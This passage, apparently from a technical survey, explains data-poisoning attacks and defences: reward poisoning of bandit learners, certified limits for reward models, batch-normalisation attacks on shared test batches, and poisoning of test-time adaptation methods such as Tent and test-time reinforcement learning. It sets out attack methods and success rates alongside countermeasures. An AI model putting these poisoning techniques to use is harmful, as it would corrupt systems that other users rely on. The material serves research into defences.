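Other choices of V give looser or tighter ceilings. For estimating an average and for linear classifiers, the paper searches among quadratic functions, so that standard optimisation software can solve the problem. It then chooses a learner's settings, such as its step size and the strength of its weight decay, to minimise ordinary error plus a multiple of the ceiling, averaged over related tasks. For a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, for example, it tunes the settings on other pairs of digits.

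For the image tasks, the certificates covered attackers who supply 1 to 5% of the data. Three kinds of simulated attack all did less harm than the certified limit, as they had to if the theorem and the code were correct. The worst harm an attacker could do lies between the simulated results and that limit, so the gap between them shows how precisely it is known.

The last experiment comes closest to preference tuning. It used HelpSteer, an open dataset of language-model responses that people scored from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. BERT, an older language model whose weights stayed fixed, processed each prompt and response, and the result was reduced to 30 features and a constant. A linear reward model with 31 weights then learned to predict the scores from these, one rating at a time. The paper presents the results for helpfulness and correctness only as graphs.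 Poorly chosen settings had higher ceilings and suffered more from the simulated attacks. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* got lower ceilings by using its certificates to tune the settings.

### Learners that see only rewards

Many systems choose an option and receive feedback only on that choice, without being shown the correct answer. CodeBot might pick one of several libraries to suggest and receive a reward of 1 if the programmer accepts it and 0 otherwise. Algorithms for this problem are called bandit algorithms, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. They must divide their choices between the option that looks best so far and others that might turn out better. One standard method, epsilon-greedy, picks at random in a small share of rounds and otherwise picks the option with the highest average reward. Another, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each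 option's average reward, with larger bonuses for options it has tried less, and picks the highest total.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proves that an attacker can mislead two common learning algorithms, epsilon-greedy and UCB, with little total change to their rewards. The attacker sees each choice and its reward, and can alter the reward before the learner receives it. To make the learner favour an inferior option, the attacker leaves that option's rewards alone and lowers the rewards of all the others until their averages fall below its average.

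Once the learner favours the target, the attacker has to alter rewards only when the learner tries another option. The number of such tries grows with log T, where T is the number of rounds, and so does the total alteration. A run of a million rounds therefore needs only about twice the alteration of a run of a thousand. Raising the target's rewards instead would take far more alteration, because the attacker would have to do it in almost every round.

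Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the total change an attacker must make to UCB's rewards to the square root of log T. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can also steer any algorithm designed for arbitrarily changing rewards that has the usual performance guarantee, and that the total change needed becomes negligible relative to T.

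An ordinary user can't alter other people's rewards. Suppose programmers accept library A 60% of the time and library B 40% of the time, and an attacker always rejects A and accepts B. To make the two libraries look equally good, the attacker must supply a sixth of all the responses. The published attacks take little effort largely because the attacker sits between the users and the learner.

Robust variants of these algorithms lose performance gradually as corruption increases. The usual measure is regret, the reward the learner misses by not always choosing the best option. Let C be the total corruption, adding up the largest change to any option's reward in each round. According to *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025), the best regret bound for the basic problem is of the order of

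C + Σ (log T)/Δₖ

where Δₖ is how much worse option k is than the best one. The second term is the ordinary cost of learning, so each unit of corruption costs the learner roughly one unit of reward. Early robust algorithms had weaker bounds that multiplied the two terms, as *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) recounts.

This C counts changes to every option, including those the learner didn't pick. An attacker who must commit before the learner chooses has to spoil the better option in nearly every round, so C grows in proportion to T. An attacker who sees the choice first adds to C only when the learner tries the better option. The learner can force this second attacker to use a larger C by trying the other options more often, but it must then do so even when nobody is attacking.

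*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies an attacker who sees the learner's choice before corrupting the reward, and assumes that the learner knows the corruption budget in advance. Clipping the observed rewards helps here too, because it caps the effective corruption in each round. Like this attacker, people who rate a suggestion act after seeing it, but they don't control everyone's rewards.

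### Decision problems that resist reward poisoning

In some problems, an attacker must make large changes to the rewards to steer even a standard learner. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies which linear Markov decision processes resist such attacks and which don't. In a linear Markov decision process, each action affects what happens next, and both the rewards and the chances of each next state are linear functions of a set of features. The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy, a rule for what to do in each state. An attack succeeds if the learner follows that policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

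Their test looks for an altered reward function that meets three conditions:

- In every state the target policy visits, the target action has a higher long-run value than any alternative, by at least some margin.
- Rewards for the target actions are unchanged, so the attacker pays nothing when the learner complies.
- The reward function stays within a fixed size limit.

If the largest achievable margin is positive, the attacker can succeed against any learner with the usual performance guarantee. If it is zero or negative, no attack works against every such learner.

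A one-step example shows how a problem can resist attack. Suppose CodeBot predicts a library's reward as θ times a single feature, which is 1 for the attacker's library and 2 for a better rival. If the attacker leaves the reward of its own library unchanged, that reward determines θ, so the rival's predicted reward stays twice as high. The attacker can lower the rival's reward each time CodeBot tries it, but experience with the attacker's library keeps restoring the old prediction, so the attacker has to keep tampering. If a second feature described only the rival, the attacker could lower that feature's weight and the problem would no longer resist the attack.

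Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run. These tasks aren't linear, so they first trained a network to approximate them linearly. The learner adopted the behaviour the attacker wanted in 97 to 100% of the cases where the test predicted that an attack would work, and the attack failed in 88 to 93% of the cases where the test predicted resistance.

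The same task could be resistant or not, depending on which approximation the network had learned. Resistance therefore depends on the features as well as the task, and there is no guarantee for the original non-linear problem. A model that keeps changing its features could lose its resistance.

### Differential privacy and the size of the group

Differential privacy was designed to hide whether a person's data was used in training, but it also limits how much that person can influence the model. A training method has this property if adding or removing one person's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε is a number chosen in advance. Training methods usually achieve it by capping the size of each person's contribution (clipping) and adding enough random noise to hide what remains.

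Suppose ε is 0.1 and, without an attacker's input, CodeBot would have a 0.1% chance of ending up recommending an insecure library. One attacker can raise that chance to at most about 0.11%, whatever they input, because e^0.1 is about 1.105.

The guarantee weakens for groups. Each person's data can raise the chance by a factor of up to e^ε, so the data of k people can raise it by a factor of up to e^(kε). Ten people could raise the chance to as much as 0.27%, and fifty to nearly 15%. With seventy, the upper limit passes 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules out success, though the group could still fail.

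A smaller ε protects against larger groups but needs more noise, which makes the model less accurate and slower to learn from honest users. The guarantee also depends on what the system counts as a person. An attacker with seventy accounts counts as a group of seventy if the system treats each account as a person, and so does a single user who sends seventy ratings if the system protects individual ratings. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* notes that differential privacy gives statistical guarantees in some limited poisoning settings.

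### Why the guarantees don't carry over to large networks

Differential privacy can work for large neural networks as well as simple models, because engineers can clip the gradients and add noise to them in both cases. Most of the other guarantees depend on the model being linear, so that an input's features stay the same while the weights change. Updating a neural network also changes the features, so a filter or certificate calculated for the current model may not apply to the updated one.

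Clipping limits how far an update can move a model's weights, but in a large network this doesn't put a fixed limit on how much an answer can change. If clipping limits the length of an update to c, the output for an input v changes by at most about c times the length of ∇f(v), which lists how sensitive that output is to each weight. For a linear model, this length is the size of the input, which the operator can limit. For a large network, it depends on the current weights and can differ greatly between inputs.

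The certificates are also hard to compute for large models. A quadratic V needs about 500 coefficients for the 31-weight reward model, but about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a model with a billion weights. ServiceNow's account of the work, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, presents the method as a way to protect reward models in reinforcement learning. The experiments support that only for a small linear model on top of a fixed network, and the paper leaves deep learning to future research.

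The filter results have a similar gap, since Wang and colleagues leave neural networks, attacks on a single chosen answer, and backdoors to future work. Backdoors change a model's behaviour only when a trigger appears. In a large network, many different weight settings can produce the same bad answer, so an attacker who can't reach one of them may still reach another.

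## How one test input changes other predictions through batch normalisation

Some networks, mostly image classifiers, recompute their batch-normalisation statistics while in use. In these networks, one person's input can change the answer another person gets, even though the weights stay the same.

Such a network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces many channels of numbers, or signals. One channel might respond to vertical edges and another to fur. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each channel:

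rescaled signal = γ × (signal − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

Here γ and β are ordinary weights, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the network calculates the mean and variance afresh for each batch, averaging over every position in every image.

Engineers normally freeze the statistics at release. The frozen values are usually running averages collected during training, as *Delving into the Estimation Shift of Batch Normalization in a Network* (2022) describes. *Batch Normalization* (2015), which introduced the technique, explains that using the current batch makes training efficient, but that the output should depend only on the input once the model is in use. With frozen statistics, the layer applies the same multiplication and addition to everyone's signals.

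*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) points out that gradient descent neither uses nor updates the frozen statistics. Recomputing them therefore requires only some inputs to average over, without a loss, gradient or correct answers.

### Why researchers started recomputing the statistics

Frozen statistics work well for images like those in the training data. If fog or a dirty lens changes the images, the signals can fall outside the range that later layers learned to handle, and the network makes mistakes, often with high confidence.

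*Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) proposed recalculating the mean and variance from each batch of test inputs, which took a one-line change to the code. Large services that recognise images or predict clicks on advertisements already process inputs in batches because their hardware works more efficiently that way. The service therefore has a few milliseconds to examine the whole batch before it answers.

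They tested the method on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and other damage to photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. The method gave the best result they knew of for a model without extra data augmentation or changes to training. Results were mixed when the images changed in more natural ways and when the models were pre-trained.

Nado and colleagues knew that frozen statistics keep each prediction independent of the rest of the batch. They treated losing this independence as a problem for measuring accuracy, because errors within a batch are no longer separate evidence. They did not discuss someone exploiting the dependence between predictions.

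Later adaptation methods also computed the normalisation statistics from test inputs, and many added small weight updates. An operator who wants the accuracy gain from adaptation can't simply go back to fixed training statistics. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports that adaptation raised accuracy on damaged images by more than 5 to more than 12 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Methods that kept their weight updates but returned to the training statistics lost all of that gain.

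### Twenty signals in one channel

Suppose a batch contains 19 benign images, each producing one signal in a given channel. The signals have mean 0 and variance 1, so normalisation leaves them unchanged if γ is 1 and β is 0. An attacker then adds an image whose signal is 20.

The mean rises to 20/20 = 1. The average of the squared signals is (19 + 400)/20 = 20.95, so the variance is 20.95 − 1² = 19.95 and the standard deviation is about 4.47. A benign signal of 2 now becomes (2 − 1)/4.47, or about 0.22, even though the user sent the same image and the model's weights are unchanged.

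A defence called MedBN, short for median batch normalisation, subtracts the median instead of the mean. If the benign median is 0, adding one input leaves the median at or very near 0. But MedBN measures the spread by averaging squared distances from the median, and the attacker's signal raises that average to 20.95. MedBN divides by the square root of this average, about 4.58, so the benign signal of 2 shrinks to about 0.44.

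| Benign signal | With the mean, after the attack | With MedBN, after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| −2 | −0.67 | −0.44 |

The median keeps each signal on the correct side of zero, which matters because many networks then replace negative values with zero. With the ordinary mean, that step would erase the signal of 0.5. Neither method restores the signals' original sizes. A third option is to use medians for both the centre and the spread, so that one extreme input would hardly affect either.

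Raising the attacker's signal further has a limited effect, because it increases the channel's variance as well as its mean. If a share p of the batch takes the same very large value, every benign signal in the channel ends up near −√(p/(1 − p)). For p = 5% this is about −0.23, whatever the batch size. The benign signals become almost identical, so the channel no longer distinguishes one benign image from another.

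A single input matters less in a larger batch. With 199 benign signals instead of 19, the attacker's signal of 20 would reduce the signal of 2 only to about 1.10. Real attackers also can't set a signal directly. They choose pixel values within a fixed range and have to find an image that produces useful signals across many channels and layers at once.

### An attack on someone else's image

Wu and colleagues showed that such images exist. In each trial, they took a batch of 200 images, picked one at random as the victim and picked a wrong label for it. The attacker could submit a few images of its own but couldn't alter the victim's. It searched for the images that minimise

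loss(network's output for the victim, wrong label)

where the output depends on the statistics of the whole batch. The loss is low when the network gives the wrong label a high probability. The search calculates how each pixel in the attacker's images affects the loss through the means and variances, adjusts the pixels slightly, and repeats this 500 times. In the main tests, the attacker could submit any valid image, however strange it looked.

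The attacker in this study knows the network's current weights and can see everyone else's images in the batch. Wu and colleagues give a malicious insider as an example. Even an insider would struggle to finish 500 rounds of calculation in the milliseconds before a live service answers, so the results describe a worst case. They don't show what an attacker could do with substitute images.

The table gives the share of trials in which the network assigned the chosen wrong label to the victim image. The network recomputed only its batch normalisation statistics. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain small, damaged images in 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

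| Dataset | 2.5% malicious | 5% malicious | 10% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | not reported | 26% | 55% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | not reported | 47% | 94% | 100% |
| ImageNet-C | 81% | 99% | 100% | not reported |

On ImageNet-C, attacks using ten malicious images in a batch of 200 succeeded in 99.47% of trials. Against five methods that also adjust some weights, the success rate was between 92.80% and 98.67%. The attacker's calculation ignored those weight updates. Including them took about ten times as long and usually changed the success rate by less than one percentage point, so nearly all of the effect came through the batch normalisation statistics.

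Wu and colleagues then varied the attack and the network:

- **General harm.** When the attacker tried to spoil all the benign predictions, 10% malicious images raised the error rate on ImageNet-C from 48% to 79%.
- **Sparing the other images.** On CIFAR-10-C with 20% malicious images, an attacker who also tried to keep the other predictions correct still succeeded more than 75% of the time. Accuracy on those images fell by only about 2 points, which an operator could easily miss.
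- **Less conspicuous images.** When the attacker could change ordinary images only by an almost invisible amount, it needed 32 of the 200 images to reach nearly 100% on ImageNet-C. Images altered to look snowy or foggy succeeded 64% and 84% of the time with 20.
- **Type of damage.** With five malicious images, the attack succeeded on all the victims with defocus blur but on only 48% of those with altered brightness, which the network found easiest to classify.
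- **Network design.** Wu and colleagues first suspected that networks with more batch-normalisation layers were more vulnerable. On CIFAR-10-C this held with 40 malicious images but not with ten, when VGG-19, the network with the fewest such layers, was the easiest to attack.

Their first countermeasure was to start from an adversarially trained network, which is one trained on images designed to fool it. This cut the attack's success rate on ImageNet-C by about 80% with eight malicious images, but with 32 the attack still worked more than 70% of the time.

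The second was to make the statistics themselves harder to move, partly by mixing in the frozen ones:

mean used = τ × training mean + (1 − τ) × batch mean

The variance follows the same rule. With τ = 1 the network behaves like the frozen one, and with τ = 0 it uses only the batch's statistics. In the example with 20 signals, τ = 0.6 gives a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 8.58, so the benign signal of 2 becomes 0.55 instead of 0.22. In the ImageNet-C tests, accuracy began to fall only above τ = 0.6. At that setting, attacks using 20 malicious images succeeded about 20% of the time against adversarially trained networks.

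The attack disturbed the later layers most, so Wu and colleagues also tried using only training statistics in the last few layers. Combined with mixing, this lowered the attack's success rate by about 50% for a standard network and 40% for an adversarially trained one, with almost no loss of accuracy. They warn that an attacker with more images could still succeed.

### Replacing the mean with a median

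*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single malicious value can move a mean by any amount, but a median stays within the range of the benign values as long as the attacker controls less than half of the batch. Clipped ratings had the same threshold of one half.

The theorem covers only the centre of the signals. MedBN still measures their spread with an average, which one input can inflate without limit, so the evidence for the method as a whole comes from experiments.

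Park and colleagues repeated Wu's attack on more severely damaged images, again in batches of 200. The attacker knew about the defence and supplied 20% of the images for the two CIFAR datasets and 10% for ImageNet-C. The table shows how often the victim received the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

| Statistics the network uses | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance of the batch | 83.9% | 91.8% | 97.8% |
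| Wu and colleagues' mixture with training statistics | 33.9% | 16.6% | 32.2% |
| Moving average over past batches | 18.2% | 8.7% | 11.0% |
| MedBN | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| MedBN with a moving average | 8.7% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Medians for both centre and spread | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Without an attack, MedBN raised the error rate from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C, from 40.1% to 40.8% on CIFAR-100-C and from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C. Using medians for both the centre and the spread raised the ImageNet-C error to 85.1%, so Park and colleagues kept the average for the spread. For bell-shaped data, the median distance from the centre is only about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so dividing by it produces larger signals than the network was trained on. This mismatch may explain part of the lost accuracy.

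MedBN helped less against attacks on all the benign images. On CIFAR-10-C, such an attack raised the error to 31.0% with ordinary statistics and 22.3% with MedBN, still well above the 15.2% without an attack. On ImageNet-C, MedBN removed almost all of the attack's effect, but its error under attack was 69.7%, about 3 points higher than an ordinary network's error without an attack.

MedBN also worked in a smaller test on street scenes, where the network labels every pixel. Each batch held three images, one of them malicious. The attacker changed the label of a chosen pixel in another image 69% of the time with ordinary statistics and never with MedBN.

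Park and colleagues also tested an attack that kept the median of the malicious signals close to the benign median. It succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the standard attack on the same method. The extra requirement made the attack weaker, so the result doesn't show how well MedBN would resist an attack designed to exploit its remaining average.

Filtering out inputs on which the network is unsure doesn't solve the problem either. Park and colleagues tested two such filters. Malicious images made up 20% of the batch before filtering and still at least 15% afterwards, because the network was confident about many of them.

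MedBN performed less well in two tests from 2026. In May, *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reported a newer attack that succeeded against it about 80% of the time. The attacker knows the originally released weights but not the other users' images or the adaptation method, so it needs much less information than Wu's. Unlike Wu's attacker, however, it can choose a visual mark that the targeted images carry. Nguyen and Nguyen explain that inputs designed to shift ordinary batch statistics can also shift the median-based ones. The median therefore offers little assurance against attacks other than the one Park and colleagues tested.

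Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, combined MedBN with Tent, a method that recomputes the statistics and also adjusts γ and β. They used separate models to prepare altered images that a classifier would get wrong, then fed these to the adapting network. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the results with every image altered were:

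| Network | Average accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 37.6% |
| Tent | 27.8% |
| Tent with MedBN | 25.0% |

MedBN's guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who controls the whole batch, so these figures don't contradict the theorem. They also measure errors on the altered images, not on someone else's untouched image. MedBN's effect on accuracy without an attack is easier to compare with the earlier results. Across the three datasets Koziak and Guo used, MedBN lowered Tent's accuracy by up to 4.1 points.

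Their own defence, SAFER, makes several blurred or otherwise altered copies of each image and gives more weight to the copies that produce similar internal features in the network. It raised Tent's accuracy under the full attack to about 80%, while lowering accuracy on unaltered PACS images by less than one point. Simply compressing the images as JPEGs raised accuracy under the attack to about 76%. SAFER failed when Koziak and Guo designed an attack that accounted for its random alterations.

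### What remains after the batch

If a network calculates its statistics from the current batch alone, an attacker can affect only that batch, and a signal of 2 in the next batch comes out as 2 again.

Some systems instead keep a moving average, which gives steadier statistics when batches are small or unusual. Park and colleagues tested this version:

new mean = 0.8 × old mean + 0.2 × batch mean

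The variance follows the same rule as the mean, and both start from their training values. This is the same running average, with a step size of 0.2, that we used for CodeBot's library score. Averaging reduces the immediate effect of a malicious input but carries some of it into later batches.

In the 20-signal example, suppose the old mean is 0 and the old variance is 1. The poisoned batch moves them to 0.2 and 4.79, so the benign signal of 2 becomes 0.82 instead of 0.22. After ten further batches of ordinary images, a signal of 2 still becomes only 1.67, and after twenty it becomes 1.96. People who never shared a batch with the attacker therefore get slightly different results for a while.

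The moving average helps less with each consecutive batch the attacker poisons. After ten such batches, the signal of 2 has fallen to 0.26, close to the 0.22 it would reach without averaging. A smaller step would only delay this, as with the library score.

Park and colleagues compared a general-harm attack on one batch with the same attack on every batch, using CIFAR-10-C. The error rate rose from 21.7% to 28.8% with the moving average, but it also rose from 31.0% to 35.3% in the network that used only the current batch, which carries nothing over from earlier batches. Some of the increase must therefore have another cause, and the experiment doesn't show how much came from what the moving average carried over.

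Ordinary users can shift the statistics too. If most of the images in a batch are night scenes, the mean and variance mostly reflect those scenes, and the network uses them to rescale a daytime photograph in the same batch. Koziak and Guo report that earlier researchers found that standard adaptation methods failed when successive inputs were similar, as frames from one camera are.

### Which models are exposed

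One person's input can change another person's prediction in this way only if the model has batch-normalisation layers, recomputes their statistics while in use, and mixes different people's inputs in a batch or a moving average. An image classifier with frozen statistics is not affected, however its server groups the inputs. A copy on someone's phone that adapts only to that person's photographs is also unaffected, unless another person can get images into its input.

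Most of the models in these experiments are ResNets, a long-established family of image networks. Koziak and Guo used one with 18 layers in 2026, and Nguyen and Nguyen used ones with 32 and 50 layers. The researchers all attacked research models on standard image collections, not a commercial service, so their results don't show how many products recompute normalisation statistics from different customers' inputs together. Wu and colleagues note that methods which adapt to each input separately avoid the problem but usually gain less accuracy.

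Most language models use layer normalisation or a close variant, which takes its averages in a different direction. Batch normalisation compares one channel across many inputs. Layer normalisation compares the many signals within a single input:

mean for one input = (signal 1 + signal 2 + … + signal H) / H

where H is the number of signals in the layer. *Layer Normalization* (2016), which introduced the method, notes that it works even with a batch of one. It suits text because passages vary in length, which can make batch statistics unreliable, as *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains. It also works identically in training and in service, so there are no statistics to freeze at release. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, counts this as a key advantage over batch normalisation.

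If the 20 inputs in the example went through layer normalisation instead, the attacker's signal of 20 would affect only the mean and variance used to normalise the attacker's own input. The outputs for the other 19 inputs would not change. A language-model server that uses layer normalisation can therefore process many customers' requests together without one request affecting how another is normalised. But if the model also takes gradient steps on those requests, one customer's request can still affect another's output through the weights.

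## Experiments with models that retrain on the inputs they are given

Some systems take gradient steps on their users' inputs without any ratings or corrections. They derive the training signal from the model's own outputs, usually its confidence or its most frequent answer. Users can't specify which answer is right, but their choice of inputs determines which of the model's existing tendencies the next update strengthens.

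### Making predictions more confident

Tent, the method that Koziak and Guo combined with MedBN, trains an image classifier to be more confident. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, measure confidence by entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. Entropy is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when every class is equally likely. After answering each batch, Tent takes a gradient step that lowers the entropy of its predictions. It changes only γ and β in the normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of the weights.

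This can work because confident predictions are right more often than unsure ones. On the most heavily damaged CIFAR-10-C images, the error rate was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with recomputed batch statistics and 14.3% with Tent.

A small example shows what the rule does to a wrong prediction. Suppose CodeBot has to say whether some code contains a bug. It gives "bug" a probability p, and a single weight z holds the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The derivative of H with respect to z is −z × p(1 − p), so one gradient step is

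new z = z + η × z × p(1 − p)

The added term always has the same sign as z, whether or not the code really has a bug, so each step moves CodeBot further towards the answer it already rates as more likely. With η = 1, ten steps on the same code raise a probability of 60% to 90%, or lower one of 40% to 10%.

A model can also reach zero entropy by giving every image the same label with complete confidence. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues tried to prevent this by adjusting a few weights shared across a whole batch. Tent lowered the error rate in most of their tests. In one difficult test, however, they adapted a network trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, and Tent raised its error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

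### Treating the majority answer as correct

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea, called test-time reinforcement learning, to language models. The model answers the same question many times, typically 64. The system treats the most frequent answer as correct, gives a reward of 1 to each response that reached it and 0 to the others, and updates the weights to make the rewarded responses more likely.

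Suppose CodeBot has to say what a short function returns. It answers 12 in 40% of its attempts, 15 in 35% and 9 in 25%, and the right answer is 15. If the system samples enough attempts, 12 wins the vote. Suppose also that each answer has its own score and that a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With a step size of 1, one update raises the probability of 12 to 49% and lowers that of 15 to 29%. After five updates, the probabilities are 79% and 11%. If 15 had started at 40% and 12 at 35%, five updates would have made CodeBot right 79% of the time.

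The method therefore helps when the right answer is already the most common one, which is often the case in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, after training on the competition's questions without the answers. The gains can exceed what voting alone gives, because the votes become more accurate as the model improves. In one run with a smaller model, the average score after training was more than 20 points above the original model's majority-vote score.

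Zuo and colleagues also explain why a wrong vote does less harm than it might. Suppose the right answer is 15, and out of ten attempts, three give 12, two give 15 and the rest give five different wrong answers. The system rewards 12 by mistake but correctly gives the other five wrong answers nothing. On AIME 2024, the initial vote picked the right answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The 92% figure makes the training signal look better than it is on questions where the vote is wrong, because every rewarded response to those questions is wrong and every correct response gets nothing.

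The method gained less on harder questions. On a standard set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 45 points at the easiest of five levels and by 17 at the hardest. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the model starting with too little knowledge. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the most frequent answer can reflect a systematic bias. If it does, sampling more attempts makes the wrong answer more certain to win the vote.

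Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers, so a wrong answer can be rejected even if it is the most common. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong. But *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still describes the field as lacking a formal account of when the labels a model makes for itself are reliable.

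### Carrying the weights over or resetting them

Whether this affects other people depends on what happens to the updated weights. Test-time training of language models normally discards them after each answer (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026, *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*). When they are discarded, a user can strengthen the model's tendencies only for their own query.

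In their original experiments, Tent and test-time reinforcement learning carried the weights over from one input to the next. This is hard to avoid with Tent because each update comes after the answer and so affects only later batches. If an operator restored γ and β after every batch, only the recomputed statistics would still adapt the model, unless the network processed each batch twice.

Carrying weights over can ruin a model even without an attack. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested adaptation methods on streams of 7.5 million damaged images, in which one kind of damage gradually turned into another. The table gives average accuracy on their easy and medium streams. ETA is a version of Tent that skips images that the model is unsure of or that resemble earlier ones. The RDumb method uses ETA's training signal but restores the original weights every 1,000 batches.

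| Method | Easy stream | Medium stream |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% |
| Recomputed batch statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% |

ETA and RDumb differ mainly in the reset, so the gap between 1.1% and 38.9% is a fair measure of how much carried-over errors can hurt performance. The problem had not shown up in shorter tests, and ETA had looked stable on a stream a tenth as long.

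Like restoring a checkpoint, a reset undoes an attacker's work but also erases what the model has usefully learned. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) therefore proposes resetting only when the model's predictions start to concentrate in a few classes, and mostly in the layers near the output. This should catch collapse like Tent's, but it may miss an attacker who spreads the errors evenly over the classes, as an existing attack does.

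### Poisoning a model without seeing its weights

The 2023 attack by Wu and colleagues on batch statistics required access to the network's live weights and other people's images. TePA, another attack from that year, required neither. According to *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024), TePA's attacker trains a separate network on the same data as the target, uses it to prepare images that maximise entropy, and feeds them to the target before any ordinary user arrives. Su and colleagues object that an attacker can't usually submit images before ordinary users do.

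Their own attacker knows the network's design and its originally released weights, which are public for many image models. It doesn't know the current weights, can't see other users' images, and has to send its own images while the service is running. It also can't test many versions of an image on the live model, because each query changes the model and many queries from one account might raise an alarm.

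The attacker gets around this by keeping a copy of the model that starts with the released weights. Each time the service returns its probabilities for the attacker's images, the attacker trains the copy to match them. The attacker then uses the copy to prepare the next images, adjusting their pixels over 40 rounds. The attacker also keeps the images' internal features close to those of ordinary images, so that what the model learns from them carries over to other people's images.

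Su and colleagues designed two kinds of poisoned image. The first kind leads the model to split its probability among wrong classes and give the true class almost none, so a method like Tent then makes the model more confident in a wrong class. The second kind makes the model confident in a wrong class from the start, so the image passes filters that reject low-confidence predictions. Su and colleagues also spread the second kind's wrong labels across the classes, because some methods give less weight to images from an over-represented class.

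The table shows error rates on ordinary users' images from CIFAR-10-C. The attacker's images arrived in separate batches between other users' batches, so the damage had to come mainly through the updated weights. A network that never adapted had an error rate of 43.8%.

| Method | What it adds to Tent's approach | No attack | TePA's images, sent during service | Unsure images | Confidently wrong images |
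|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | – | 19.7% | 33.8% | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| EATA | Skips unsure or repetitive images and keeps weights near their original values | 18.0% | 23.4% | 29.7% | 45.2% |
| SAR | Uses a training rule meant to be less sensitive to bad labels | 18.9% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | Learns from a slowly changing average of its own weights and from altered copies of each image | 16.5% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
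| ROID | Keeps mixing in the original weights | 16.4% | 18.8% | 17.0% | 19.1% |

Under attack, Tent performed far worse than no adaptation, and EATA lost its whole advantage. The attack hardly affected CoTTA and ROID. Su and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated the danger, which is fair for CoTTA and ROID but not for Tent.

The results varied with the dataset. On ImageNet-C, the worst attack raised Tent's error from 63.5% to 78.0%, which was still better than the unadapted network's 82.1%. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error was 60.3% without an attack, compared with 46.2% for the unadapted network, and the attack raised it to 92.1%.

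Keeping the live weights secret gave almost no protection. Against Tent, the best attack reached 63.0% error using only the released weights, 73.9% using a copy the attacker kept up to date, and 73.6% using the live weights. But updating the copy requires the probability of every class, which a service could withhold by returning only its top answer.

To find out which defences mattered, Su and colleagues added them one at a time to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C:

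- **Skipping unsure images** cut the error under the first attack from 73.9% to 35.9%, but under the second only from 54.1% to 46.2%.
- **Training on altered copies**, so that the model has to give an image and its altered versions the same label, brought the two figures down to 20.1% and 24.0%.
- **Averaging the weights over time** brought both to about 20%, close to the error without an attack. The average moves a thousandth of the way towards the current weights at each step.
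- **Restoring a random 1% of the weights** at each step helped when used alone, with errors of 50.7% and 29.7%, but added nothing to the other three.

The average follows the same rule as CodeBot's library score, with η = 0.001. In CodeBot's case, a small step only delayed a sustained campaign, and it may do the same here over a longer stream. Su and colleagues designed the second attack to get past confidence filters, but they didn't design either attack to survive the alterations. An attacker who prepared images to survive them might do better.

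The study is realistic about what the attacker knows, but less realistic about how much the attacker can send. The attacker supplied half of all the images and could change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range. On a busy service, one person would rarely supply close to half the traffic. Sending the same number of images in a short period made the attacks only slightly stronger on average.

### Merging models that adapt separately

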